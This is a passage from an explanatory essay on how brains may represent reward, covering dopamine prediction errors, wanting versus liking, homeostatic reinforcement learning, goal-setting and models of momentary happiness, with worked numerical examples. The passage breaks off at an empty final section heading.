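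Dopamine responses to flavour are harder to explain by reward alone. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, unexpectedly changed either the number or the flavour of the drops that rats received. Dopamine neurons increased their firing in both cases. If a rat values two flavours equally, swapping them produces no error in predicted value, so the neurons seem to respond to an error in predicting what the reward is. However, the increase alone shows only that the flavour was unexpected. We would need a pattern across several neurons to tell which flavour arrived.

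In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that does not include reward. They trained mice to choose left or right according to a sound, and measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. The signal there reflected how unexpected the animal's own movement was, given the sound. If a mouse's tendency to go left after a certain sound has a strength of 0.2, going left produces an error of 0.8, whether or not it earns a reward. When the strength has risen to 0.9 after many repetitions, the error is 0.1.

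Experiments that manipulated the action prediction error showed that it strengthens links between sounds and actions that the mouse has repeated. It could explain how a habit forms without an estimate of what the habit is worth. But modelling and experiments also showed that this signal cannot guide an animal to reward by itself, because it strengthens bad actions as readily as good ones. The mouse needs the reward prediction error to find the right action, and the action prediction error then makes that action stable.

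Other dopamine signals do not easily fit the classic theory either. Sousa's thesis notes that dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum also fire in response to threats, which should produce a negative reward prediction error. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues report in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* that different sets of dopamine neurons in mice represented sounds, movements and rewards differently and sent signals to different parts of the brain.

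How far this diversity undermines the classic finding depends on which dopamine responses we count. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that dopamine activity varies greatly during movement, but it describes the brief prediction-error response as rather stereotyped, varying between neurons in a single parameter. On this view, a uniform reward prediction error coexists with other dopamine activity. This is compatible with the results on flavour and habit, but it means we cannot treat every change in dopamine as a change in reward.

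### Learning by looking back

Dopamine may not signal reward prediction errors at all. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong and colleagues (2022) propose that animals learn by looking back from an important event to what tends to come before it, and that dopamine helps mark the events whose causes are worth learning.

Suppose a tone sounds 20 times an hour and food comes 10 times, always after a tone. An animal that looks back from each food delivery will find that a tone came first 100% of the time. It can multiply that figure by the ratio of food deliveries to tones, 10/20, to get the chance that food will follow a tone, which is 50%. It can therefore learn to predict food without correcting a forecast at every step.

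In one test, Jeong and colleagues gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random times, and the dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. According to the classic theory, the response should start high, because the drops are unexpected, and then stay the same or fall as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Jeong and colleagues' model predicts the growth, because the mouse is learning how the drops relate to one another and to what surrounds them.

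Defenders of the classic theory reply that its predictions depend on how the animal divides up its situation. For example, if an experimenter adds free food between the tones, the dopamine response to the tone shrinks. On the backward-looking account, this happens because the tone has become a less distinctive cause of food. The classic theory can also explain it, because the free food makes the silence between tones more valuable. If the tone predicts 0.8 and the value of the silence rises from 0 to 0.5, the error at the tone falls from 0.8 to 0.3, ignoring discounting. Since both theories explain the basic effect, only more specific experiments can separate them. The classic theory could become untestable, as the reward hypothesis could through redescription, unless its defenders specify how the animal divides up its situation before they see the data.

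Evidence from brain circuits is harder to adjust in this way. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes experiments that stimulated neurons in the striatum and measured how dopamine neurons responded. The response closely followed γV(now) − V(a moment ago), the part of the prediction error that compares two forecasts. During long stimulation, the response settled below the resting level, and further below when the stimulation was stronger, as the formula predicts. With γ = 0.9, a constant forecast of 1 gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and a constant forecast of 2 gives 1.8 − 2 = −0.2.

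This shows that the circuit can do the subtraction, but not whether the stimulated neurons signal predicted reward during normal learning. It also does not explain the growing response to randomly delivered sugar. Even if Jeong and colleagues are right, a mouse still needs some measure of which events are important enough that it should look back for their causes. That measure might be a single number, but it would serve a different purpose from reward in the classic theory.

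### Whether choice needs a common currency

A brain could learn from many signals and still need one number to choose. When someone chooses between a sandwich and ten dollars, the brain seems to need to put both on the same scale, which neuroscientists call a common currency. The claim that the brain has a common currency is separate from the one about dopamine, because it concerns how the brain compares options, regardless of which signals it learned from.

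Economists have long argued that people who choose consistently behave as if they valued every option on a single scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, argue that the brain has such a scale. They pooled 13 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Across different kinds of reward, the activity that tracked how much people valued the options overlapped in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the frontal lobes. An earlier review by Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) also identified a consistent set of brain responses to rewards ranging from squirts of juice to cultural artifacts.

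Finding that food and money activate the same brain area is weaker evidence for a single reward number than finding that the area values them on a common scale. One small volume of a brain scan contains many neurons, so separate groups for food and money could lie side by side in it. A common scale also requires that a sandwich and a sum of money produce equal activity when the person is indifferent between them. Levy and Glimcher examined this in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), in which hungry and thirsty volunteers made risky choices for money, food and water. Activity in a region around the hypothalamus mainly tracked the value of food, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex mainly tracked that of money. Two areas tracked both, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented them on a scale suitable for choosing between them.

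Recordings from single cells support the same conclusion. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons fired according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was.

Dopamine responses may already reflect utility, the subjective value that governs choice, at least for juice. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, animals saw cues for gambles with equal odds of 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres of juice, 0.5 or 0.8, or 0.9 or 1.2. Winning always brought 0.15 millilitres more than the gamble's average, so neurons that tracked volume would respond equally to all three wins. The researchers had inferred the animals' utilities from their choices, and the dopamine responses followed the extra utility of each win rather than the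 extra volume.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that activity in many brain areas rises and falls with value, but dispute that this shows the brain computes value. In economics, an observer infers value from choices, and choices that fit a scale do not show that the brain computed that scale. More valuable options also tend to attract more attention and cause more arousal, so activity could follow value without representing it.

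They also point out that people can choose without computing values at all. For example, a tenant might take the cheaper of two flats unless the rents are within $50 of each other, in which case she takes the larger one.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 60 m² |
| B | $1,040 | 65 m² |
| C | $1,080 | 70 m² |

She takes B over A and C over B because in each case the rents are close and the flat she takes is larger. But she takes A over C because A is $80 cheaper. Her rule is easy to follow and doesn't require her to decide how many dollars a square metre is worth, but it makes her preferences circular. No reward function can represent these preferences, as long as a flat counts as the same outcome whatever she turned down for it.

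Hayden and Niv's other alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. A monkey that gets juice after looking left can become more likely to look left again without storing an estimate of what looking left is worth. This is a standard method in reinforcement learning, but it usually still uses a reward number to strengthen the action. The argument is therefore stronger against a common currency for comparing options than against a single reward number for learning. Habits that grow through repetition, like those of Greenstreet and colleagues' mice, come closer to working without either.

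I find neither side's evidence decisive.

The recordings show activity that could serve as a common currency, but Hayden and Niv show that choice does not require one. To test whether the brain uses one, researchers would have to change this activity and see whether choices between different kinds of goods shift by the predicted amount. They could also look for circular preferences like the tenant's. A brain that computed a fixed value for each flat would produce these only by mistake.

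Diverse dopamine signals don't rule out a single reward number, because a brain can combine many signals into one number when it has to choose. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model agent from many small agents, each with its own constant discount rate. The whole agent discounted hyperbolically, as people and other animals tend to, so value fell quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. The weights in such a combination could also change with need. The Champalimaud Foundation's account suggests that a hungry mouse might favour small, quick rewards and a sated one might wait for something better, with both using the same map.

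Even then, an agent that compares single numbers at each choice may not have a single reward function over time. Suppose an agent averages two channels, one that keeps 90% of a reward's value per step of delay and one that keeps 50%. A reward of 1 now is worth 1, and a reward of 1.8 two steps later is worth about 0.95, so the agent takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are five steps further away, they are worth about 0.31 and 0.44, and the agent prefers the larger one. Under Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, a wait can shrink the difference between two options but never reverse it. The agent violates this axiom, so no Markov reward can express its preferences, even though it compares single numbers at every choice. Experiments would have to show whether a particular animal or person combines signals this way, and with what weights.

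## Wanting, liking and bodily need

Hunger makes a rat work harder for food and makes the food taste better. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull of food "wanting" and the pleasure of eating it "liking". The two usually rise and fall together, but Berridge and Robinson argue that they depend on different brain systems and that one can change without the other. They use quotation marks because "wanting" in their sense can move an animal or a person without any conscious desire.

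### Telling wanting from liking in a rat

Researchers measure a rat's wanting by what it does to get something, such as how readily it approaches food or how much it eats, and its liking mainly by its facial expressions when it tastes something. Sweet tastes make human babies lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape. Rats react similarly. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something nasty. The experimenter runs the liquid straight into the rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat reacts to the taste even if it would have made no effort to get it.

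In experiments led by Berridge, rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum to a neurotoxin never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when sugar solution ran into their mouths, they made the same pleased faces as normal rats. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they had expected rats to enjoy sugar less without dopamine because, like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, they thought dopamine produced pleasure.

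These rats' reactions to taste could still change. When trained to dislike a sweet taste, they began to gape at it, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their pleased reactions to another sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system of other rats made them pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more pleasure in it.

Studies have found that suppressing dopamine also lowers people's ratings of how much they want a reward, but not of how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

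These results count against equating reward with pleasure. Rats without dopamine still enjoy sugar but do nothing to obtain it, so pleasure alone cannot be what motivates them. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) also concluded that dopamine is not responsible for learning about rewards, which conflicts with the theory that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. The finding that the rats learned to dislike a sweet taste supports this conclusion, but this is a narrow kind of learning. Because the rats never seek food, researchers cannot see whether they could learn which of two levers delivers it. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) treat learning as a third component of reward, separable from wanting and liking.

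### Addiction as wanting without more liking

People can become addicted to drugs that cause only weak withdrawal, such as cocaine, and many relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. This is hard to explain with older theories, which held that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to escape withdrawal. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed that repeated use makes the dopamine system of some people more reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change, which they call sensitization, can last for years. A former user who sees her old paraphernalia then feels a surge of wanting, regardless of how much she expects to enjoy the drug.

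The theory predicts that wanting grows while liking does not. In a ten-year study of drinkers, cited in Robinson and Berridge's review, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In a separate experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

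Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide evidence about the effects of too much dopamine activity. Up to 45% of patients who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which in some patients become compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Some patients also crave far more of their dopamine medication than they are prescribed, although they do not necessarily like it more than other patients do.

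In the most extreme case, researchers stimulated a rat's amygdala, a region deep in the brain that connects with the dopamine system, each time the rat encountered an electrified rod. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but this rat kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation did not make other things more pleasant, and the shocks remained unpleasant.

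A defender of reinforcement learning can still explain the rat's attraction to the rod with a single reward number. If the stimulation adds more to the reward than the shock subtracts, the rod's value rises and the rat approaches it. But that reward would not be pleasure, since nothing about the rod was pleasant. The rat's behaviour is therefore evidence against equating reward with pleasure, but not against the idea that a single number drives behaviour.

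It is less certain whether sensitization is the main cause of human addiction. Rival theories emphasize distress, habit or weakened self-control, and Robinson and Berridge accept that each contributes. They argue that habit alone cannot explain addiction because people with addictions often have to improvise to find money and a seller. Only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, so any theory must explain why most do not. Robinson and Berridge attribute this to differences in how readily people's dopamine systems become sensitized.

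### The lever that predicted salt

Wanting can also change before an animal has had any chance to learn. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, using salt water about three times as salty as the sea, which rats normally find disgusting.

During training, a metal lever came out of the wall as a sound played, and salt water then ran into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, paired with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

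After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of a severe salt shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never experienced this state. The next day, the salt lever came out but no salt followed. The rats approached the lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that was followed by nothing, so the injections had not simply made them more active.

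Liking changed along with wanting. More than 80% of the rats made pleased faces towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, before any salt had reached their mouths. Later that day the researchers delivered the salt water, and the rats' pleased reactions to it were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive to them. Several days later, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever repelled them again, though less strongly than at first, even though they had not tasted the intense salt water since.

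### What a stored value leaves out

A value learned from past rewards cannot predict this behaviour. Suppose the salt water is worth −1 to a normal rat and +1 to a salt-deprived one, and training has brought the lever's value to −1. The stored value is still −1 when the test begins, so a rat relying on it would retreat from the lever. With a step size of 0.5, the rat would have to taste the salt water once while salt-deprived to raise the lever's value to 0, and again to raise it to 0.5. But the rats received no salt water during the test, and rewards of 0 would move the value from −1 to −0.5 and then to −0.25, without ever raising it above zero.

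Some reinforcement learning agents store a model of what leads to what and calculate values only when they need them. Such an agent would also fail if it remembered the salt only as a number for how bad it had been. It has to remember the taste and recalculate the taste's value based on its current state.

Robinson and Berridge explain the salt experiment with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which modifies the learned value of a cue at the moment the animal meets it. In simplified form,

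wanting = r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ depends on the present state of the brain and body. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever still repels. If salt shortage raises κ to about 7.4, its natural logarithm is 2, and a learned value of −1 becomes +1. The addition is important, because multiplying −1 by any positive κ would leave it negative. But the same κ would also raise the lever that announced nothing from 0 to 2, and the rats ignored that lever. The boost must therefore depend on what the cue predicts as well as on the animal's state.

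A defender of reward would propose something close to this, making bodily state an input to the reward function. Salt then has a reward of −1 in a normal body and +1 in a salt-deprived one. The reward is still Markov, because the body's condition is part of the latest step, like the diner's memory of her last meal. When the rat sees the lever, it predicts the taste, evaluates it for its current bodily state, and approaches. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) describes a model that takes bodily state as an input this way and reproduces the rats' appetite for salt without relearning. Dopamine neurons also behave as if the reward had changed sign. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, their activity fell below its resting level when normal rats tasted salt, but after salt depletion it peaked higher than it had for sugar.

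This reply works only if the rat's reward function already rewards salt in a bodily state the rat has never been in, so that part of the function has to be innate. This is plausible for salt, which wild animals often lack, but would be less plausible for a drug or a banknote.

Robinson and Berridge's result also conflicts with earlier experiments, in which salt-deprived rats did not take actions that had previously brought them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. If rats evaluated every predicted outcome by their current needs, they should have acted at once. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue, such as the lever, explains the difference. A reward function that accounts for bodily need may therefore give salt the right value and still fail to predict what the rat does, unless we also know which of the rat's decisions use that function.

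### Reward as the easing of a need

Making the body an input does not explain why salt has a particular reward in a particular state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the body's needs. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and salt close to a desired level, the set point. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for eating, drinking or warming up is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

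reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10, and its drive is the square of the distance from that point. It eats two units of food:

| Level before | Drive before | Level after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is worth 20 to a hungry animal and 4 to a slightly hungry one, and is a punishment to one that has had enough. The rule also makes the animal prefer a guaranteed amount of food to a gamble with the same average amount. At level 4, two guaranteed units are worth 20, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 16 on average.

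To combine several needs, Keramati and Gutkin raise each need's distance from its set point to a power n, add the results and take the m-th root. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is still the squared distance, so the table does not change. But a large need now reduces the value of meeting a smaller one. At an energy level of 8, two units of food are worth 4 if the animal has enough water. If it is also six units short of water, the food is worth only about 0.2, because the drive falls from √(6⁴ + 2⁴), about 36.2, to √(6⁴), which is 36. This fits experiments in which one strong need suppresses interest in others, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

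Keramati and Gutkin prove that if future rewards are discounted, meaning that they count for less than immediate ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. The proof depends on discounting. An animal that starts at level 4 and eats two units at a time receives rewards of 20, 12 and 4, a total of 36. If it first starves down to level 2, it receives −28, then 28 for returning to level 4, then 20, 12 and 4, which also totals 36. Without discounting, the total depends only on the starting and finishing levels, so starving on the way does not reduce it. If each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the direct route earns about 34.0 and the detour about 24.8.

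This theory builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's proposal in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their drives. Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals prepare for needs they do not yet have. In one experiment, rats received a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A learner rewarded for reducing its drive can acquire this response, because warming up early keeps its temperature closer to the set point over the whole day. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the incentive salience model cannot explain the response, because the rat's temperature is still normal when the signal comes, so the rat has no bodily need that could amplify the cue.

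Hull's theory also did not easily explain why food injected into a vein reduces hunger but is not rewarding. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much food or water will reduce the drive, and gives the reward at once. On this account, water that bypasses the mouth is not tasted, so its estimated benefit is zero. Saccharin tastes sweet, so the brain overestimates its benefit.

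The same mechanism could explain why the salt lever attracts rats. A rat that predicts the taste of salt from the lever can estimate how far salt would reduce its new drive, so the lever can attract it before it has tasted salt while deprived. A rat that had only stored a value for each combination of lever and bodily state could not do this, because it would never have encountered the lever while salt-deprived. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* also applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt.

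Overeating is harder to explain, because an animal rewarded only for reducing its drive should stop at the set point, yet people eat dessert when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very palatable food, whatever the animal's need. If T is 5, two more units of food at level 10 give a reward of −4 + 5 = 1, so the animal goes on eating. At level 12 they would give −12 + 5 = −7, so it stops. The bonus reproduces the behaviour, but it means that not all reward comes from reducing a drive. This explanation would be more convincing if researchers could measure T independently, for example from the animal's pleased reactions to the taste, and then predict how far it will overeat.

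### One learner for all needs, or one for each

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal combines its needs into one drive before it learns anything. It could instead have a separate learner for each need. Suppose the animal climbs a dry hillside, where eating berries reduces its hunger drive by 20 and the effort raises its thirst drive by 20. If the two drives add up, the total reward is 0, and a single learner gives the hillside the same value as a place where nothing happens. Separate learners record that the hillside reduces hunger but increases thirst. If a spring later appears there, only the thirst learner has to update.

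In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of simulated agent that had to keep several bodily variables near their set points. One kind learned from a single combined measure of success. The other, which the paper calls modular, was a collection of sub-agents, each with its own need and its own reward. The sub-agents compete when the whole agent selects an action, according to the summary in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

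The modular agents coped better when the environment changed and when the number of competing needs grew. They also explored with few random moves. A standard agent has to make some random moves to discover better options, and the designer must decide how many. In a modular agent, a need that has gone unmet for a while begins to outweigh the others, and the agent goes somewhere new as a result. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), an earlier version of the work, similarly found that modular agents required very little random exploration, learned from fewer experiences, and recovered better from disturbances absent from training.

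This does not show that a single number cannot express several needs. When the rewards from separate drives add up to the total reward, the separate forecasts for any fixed way of behaving add up to the forecast of that total, as 20 and −20 add up to 0 on the hillside. Both designs can therefore have the same goal, and the modular one has an advantage in learning how to reach it. This addition fails if needs compete, as with the thirsty animal and its food, because the reward for eating depends on thirst and a learner with information only about hunger cannot calculate it.

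Dulberg and colleagues suggest that their results may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". The simulations give a reason why evolution might have favoured such a design, but they cannot show whether human brains have it.

### Goals people set themselves

Bodily needs can explain why someone eats, but few people climb a mountain or finish a crossword to restore a bodily balance. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) begin *Where does value come from?* with a problem they call the reward paradox. A program that plays a video game receives its points directly as numbers, but an animal in nature does not. It receives sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself what they are worth.

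Juechems and Summerfield answer by extending the set point from the body to the rest of life. People can form set points for financial security, health or moral worth, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings them closer. To maximise total future reward, a student choosing a career would have to compare an impossibly large number of possible lives. They suggest that she first settles on a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then looks for whatever brings her closer to it. Law school is a step towards that goal, and good exam results are a step towards law school, so she stays in to study.

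Some taxi drivers seem to behave this way, going home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. Someone who wanted as much money as possible for her time would work longer on busy days and go home early on slow ones. But Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that getting richer does not always reduce the desire for more money, which is hard to reconcile with a set point for wealth.

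In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Participants considered both how many animals were on offer and which kind they lacked. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This suggests that the brain can keep track of separate quantities and the gap between them. However, the pay favoured a balanced zoo, so people who cared only about money would have made similar choices. The evidence would be stronger if the same pattern appeared when balance earned nothing extra.

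Juechems and Summerfield present their view as an alternative to maximising reward because it gives each goal its own dimension. But their formula still defines reward as a single number, which now comes from the fall in the overall distance from the set points. They also concede that people do some things for pleasure alone, such as lingering at a party after greeting everyone they needed to see.

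Many goals can't be described as getting closer to a desired state. For example, a child might give herself ten attempts to throw a ball into a basket and count only the throws that bounce off the wall first. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson et al., 2024) represents such goals as short computer programs. Each program takes a record of what the player did and returns a score for her progress, which the paper calls reward. Programs suit such goals because people can build new goals out of familiar parts. If the child decided tomorrow that left-handed throws count double, that would add one line to her program.

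Like the diner's taste for variety, the child's rules require memory. The memory must include whether the ball has hit the wall on this throw and how many throws are left. Davidson and colleagues base their interpreter on reward machines, which keep this kind of memory by moving between a few internal states as events occur. The same event can earn different rewards in different states.

Davidson and colleagues apply the framework to a particular class of goals and acknowledge that others are harder to translate into programs. They suggest representing a goal with no single exact meaning as a range of possible programs. For example, someone who resolves to be a better friend might accept several ways of keeping score and be unsure which is right. She may also learn what being a good friend involves only by trying, in which case the program used to score her would change as she learned.

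## Whether feeling good or bad is a measure of reward

Rats without dopamine enjoy sugar but never seek it, so pleasure is not the same as wanting a reward. Pleasure could still be a measure of reward. If so, we could learn about someone's rewards by asking how she feels, and a machine that received rewards might have something like good and bad feelings. To test whether feelings measure reward, psychologists compare the quantities in reinforcement learning with valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is).

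### Three theories of valence

*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main proposals into three theories. Under the reward theory, the more rewarding something is, or the more reward it predicts, the better it feels. For example, a large pay rise is more pleasant than a small one.

According to the prediction error theory, how good or bad a person feels depends on how the reward compares with what they expected. An employee who keeps her job is sad if she expected a promotion and elated if she expected to be laid off.

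According to the counterfactual comparison theory, how good or bad someone feels depends on how the reward compares with what a different choice would have brought. An investor who makes a modest gain is pleased if the stocks she didn't buy have collapsed, but frustrated if they have soared.

Suppose a woman plays one of two slot machines. She expects $1, wins $2, and then sees that the other machine would have paid $5. The reward is 2, the prediction error is 2 − 1 = 1, and the counterfactual comparison is 2 − 5 = −3. She should feel good if her feeling measures reward, mildly good if it measures prediction error, and bad if it measures the counterfactual comparison.

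Everyday cases rarely separate the theories this clearly. All three predict that winning more feels better. People's expectations also depend on the alternatives, since an investor who sees other stocks falling will expect less from her own. So if someone enjoys a modest gain less because she expected more, this could support either the second theory or the third.

### A formula for momentary happiness

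In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues published a model that predicts how happy people say they are while gambling. On each trial, a participant chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every few trials, the screen asked how happy she was at that moment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, use a version of this model. Apart from a term they added for slow drift, it is

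Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if she chose it. If she gambled instead, EV is the average payoff of the gamble and RPE is the prediction error, the actual payoff minus that average. The baseline w₀ is her happiness apart from these events. Here γ discounts past trials, so older trials count for less.

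Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report weights of 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors in a model of happiness. If a gamble pays 0 or 2, with an average of 1, receiving 2 adds 0.35 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.15 to a person's happiness. If a gamble pays 2 or 4, with an average of 3, receiving 2 adds only 0.35 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.25. The same payoff adds less happiness in the second gamble because it is below the average instead of above it.

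The model also fitted the ratings of 18,420 people who played the game on their phones. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, not on total earnings. They add that activity in part of the striatum correlated with both the prediction errors and the happiness ratings that followed. A drug that raised dopamine levels also made people happier after some rewards. Since dopamine does not seem to make food more pleasant, momentary happiness may differ from the pleasure of a taste.

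### Mood as momentum

Eldar and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to surprise helps an animal adjust its expectations faster when many sources of reward change together. When an animal finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row, the cause is probably something general, such as rain, and the trees it has not yet visited will have more fruit too. An animal that learned about each tree separately would be slow to realise this. On their account, a run of good surprises improves the animal's mood, and a good mood makes each later reward seem larger than it is, so its expectations rise faster.

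In a simple form, with m for mood and f for how strongly mood colours the reward, the idea is

δ = (r + f·m) − V

V ← V + αδ

m ← m + η(δ − m)

The first two lines describe ordinary learning from a prediction error, except that mood changes the reward. The third defines mood as a running average of recent prediction errors, which is why Eldar and colleagues say that mood represents the momentum of reward.

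Suppose an animal expects 1 fruit from every tree, but each tree now has 2. Its mood starts at 0, and α, η and f are all 0.5.

| Tree | Mood on arrival | Reward as perceived | Error | New expectation | Mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 0.88 |
| Third | 0.88 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 1.72 | 1.16 |

Without mood, the animal would expect 1.5 fruits from each tree after one visit, but mood already makes its expectation for the third tree more accurate.

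Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among participants who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who had won on the wheel later preferred the second set, and those who had lost preferred the first. The wheel had nothing to do with either set, but it seems to have changed how rewarding the machines appeared.

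The same mechanism could go wrong if mood affects perceived rewards too strongly. A bad mood then makes outcomes seem worse, which produces more bad surprises and an even worse mood. Eventually, expectations fall so low that ordinary outcomes become good surprises, and the cycle can reverse. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

Persistent low mood could also come from learning too little from disappointment. In the earlier example, the channel that learned faster from good surprises came to expect a reward of 0.75 when the average was 0.5. A person who learned this way would be disappointed by 0.25 on average for as long as she stayed that optimistic.

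If this account is right, mood is a poor measure of how much reward someone is receiving, because it reflects recent changes in reward and also alters the reward they learn from.

### Winning a race and winning a prize

In most gambling tasks, a larger prize also produces a larger prediction error. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the size of the prize from what participants had to learn. Its 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed a random prize for each car, but participants had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In one version, the better car won 80% of the time throughout. In the other, the better car changed every 20 races.

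Suppose a participant thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning, and it wins. Her error about the probability is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. Her reward prediction error grows with the prize, from 10 − 8 = 2 for 10 points to 50 − 40 = 10 for 50 points. Only the probability error helps her predict the next race.

Happiness followed the errors about probability more closely. A model based on them explained 50% of the variation in happiness ratings in the stable version and 44% in the changing one, compared with 38% and 39% for a model based on reward prediction errors. The prizes had little effect on participants' happiness, but they did influence their choices. When the less likely winner had the higher expected value, participants bet on it 61% of the time in the stable version and 76% in the changing one.

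This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. Blain and Rutledge also tested a model in which happiness depended only on recent wins and losses, not on prizes or probabilities. It explained 57% of the variation in happiness in the stable version and 63% in the changing one. Their preferred model, which included estimated probabilities, explained 58% and 62%. A more detailed comparison favoured the preferred model in the stable version but neither model in the changing one. Participants may simply have enjoyed winning races. If a win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as a reward of 0, the error about probability is itself a reward prediction error.

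Happiness did not follow every aspect of learning either. When the better car kept changing, participants adjusted their estimates about three times as much after each race, and so relied more on recent races. But their happiness still reflected about the same number of past races as before. Blain and Rutledge expect happiness to follow the size of rewards in a task where people have to learn those sizes.

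### How much each theory explains

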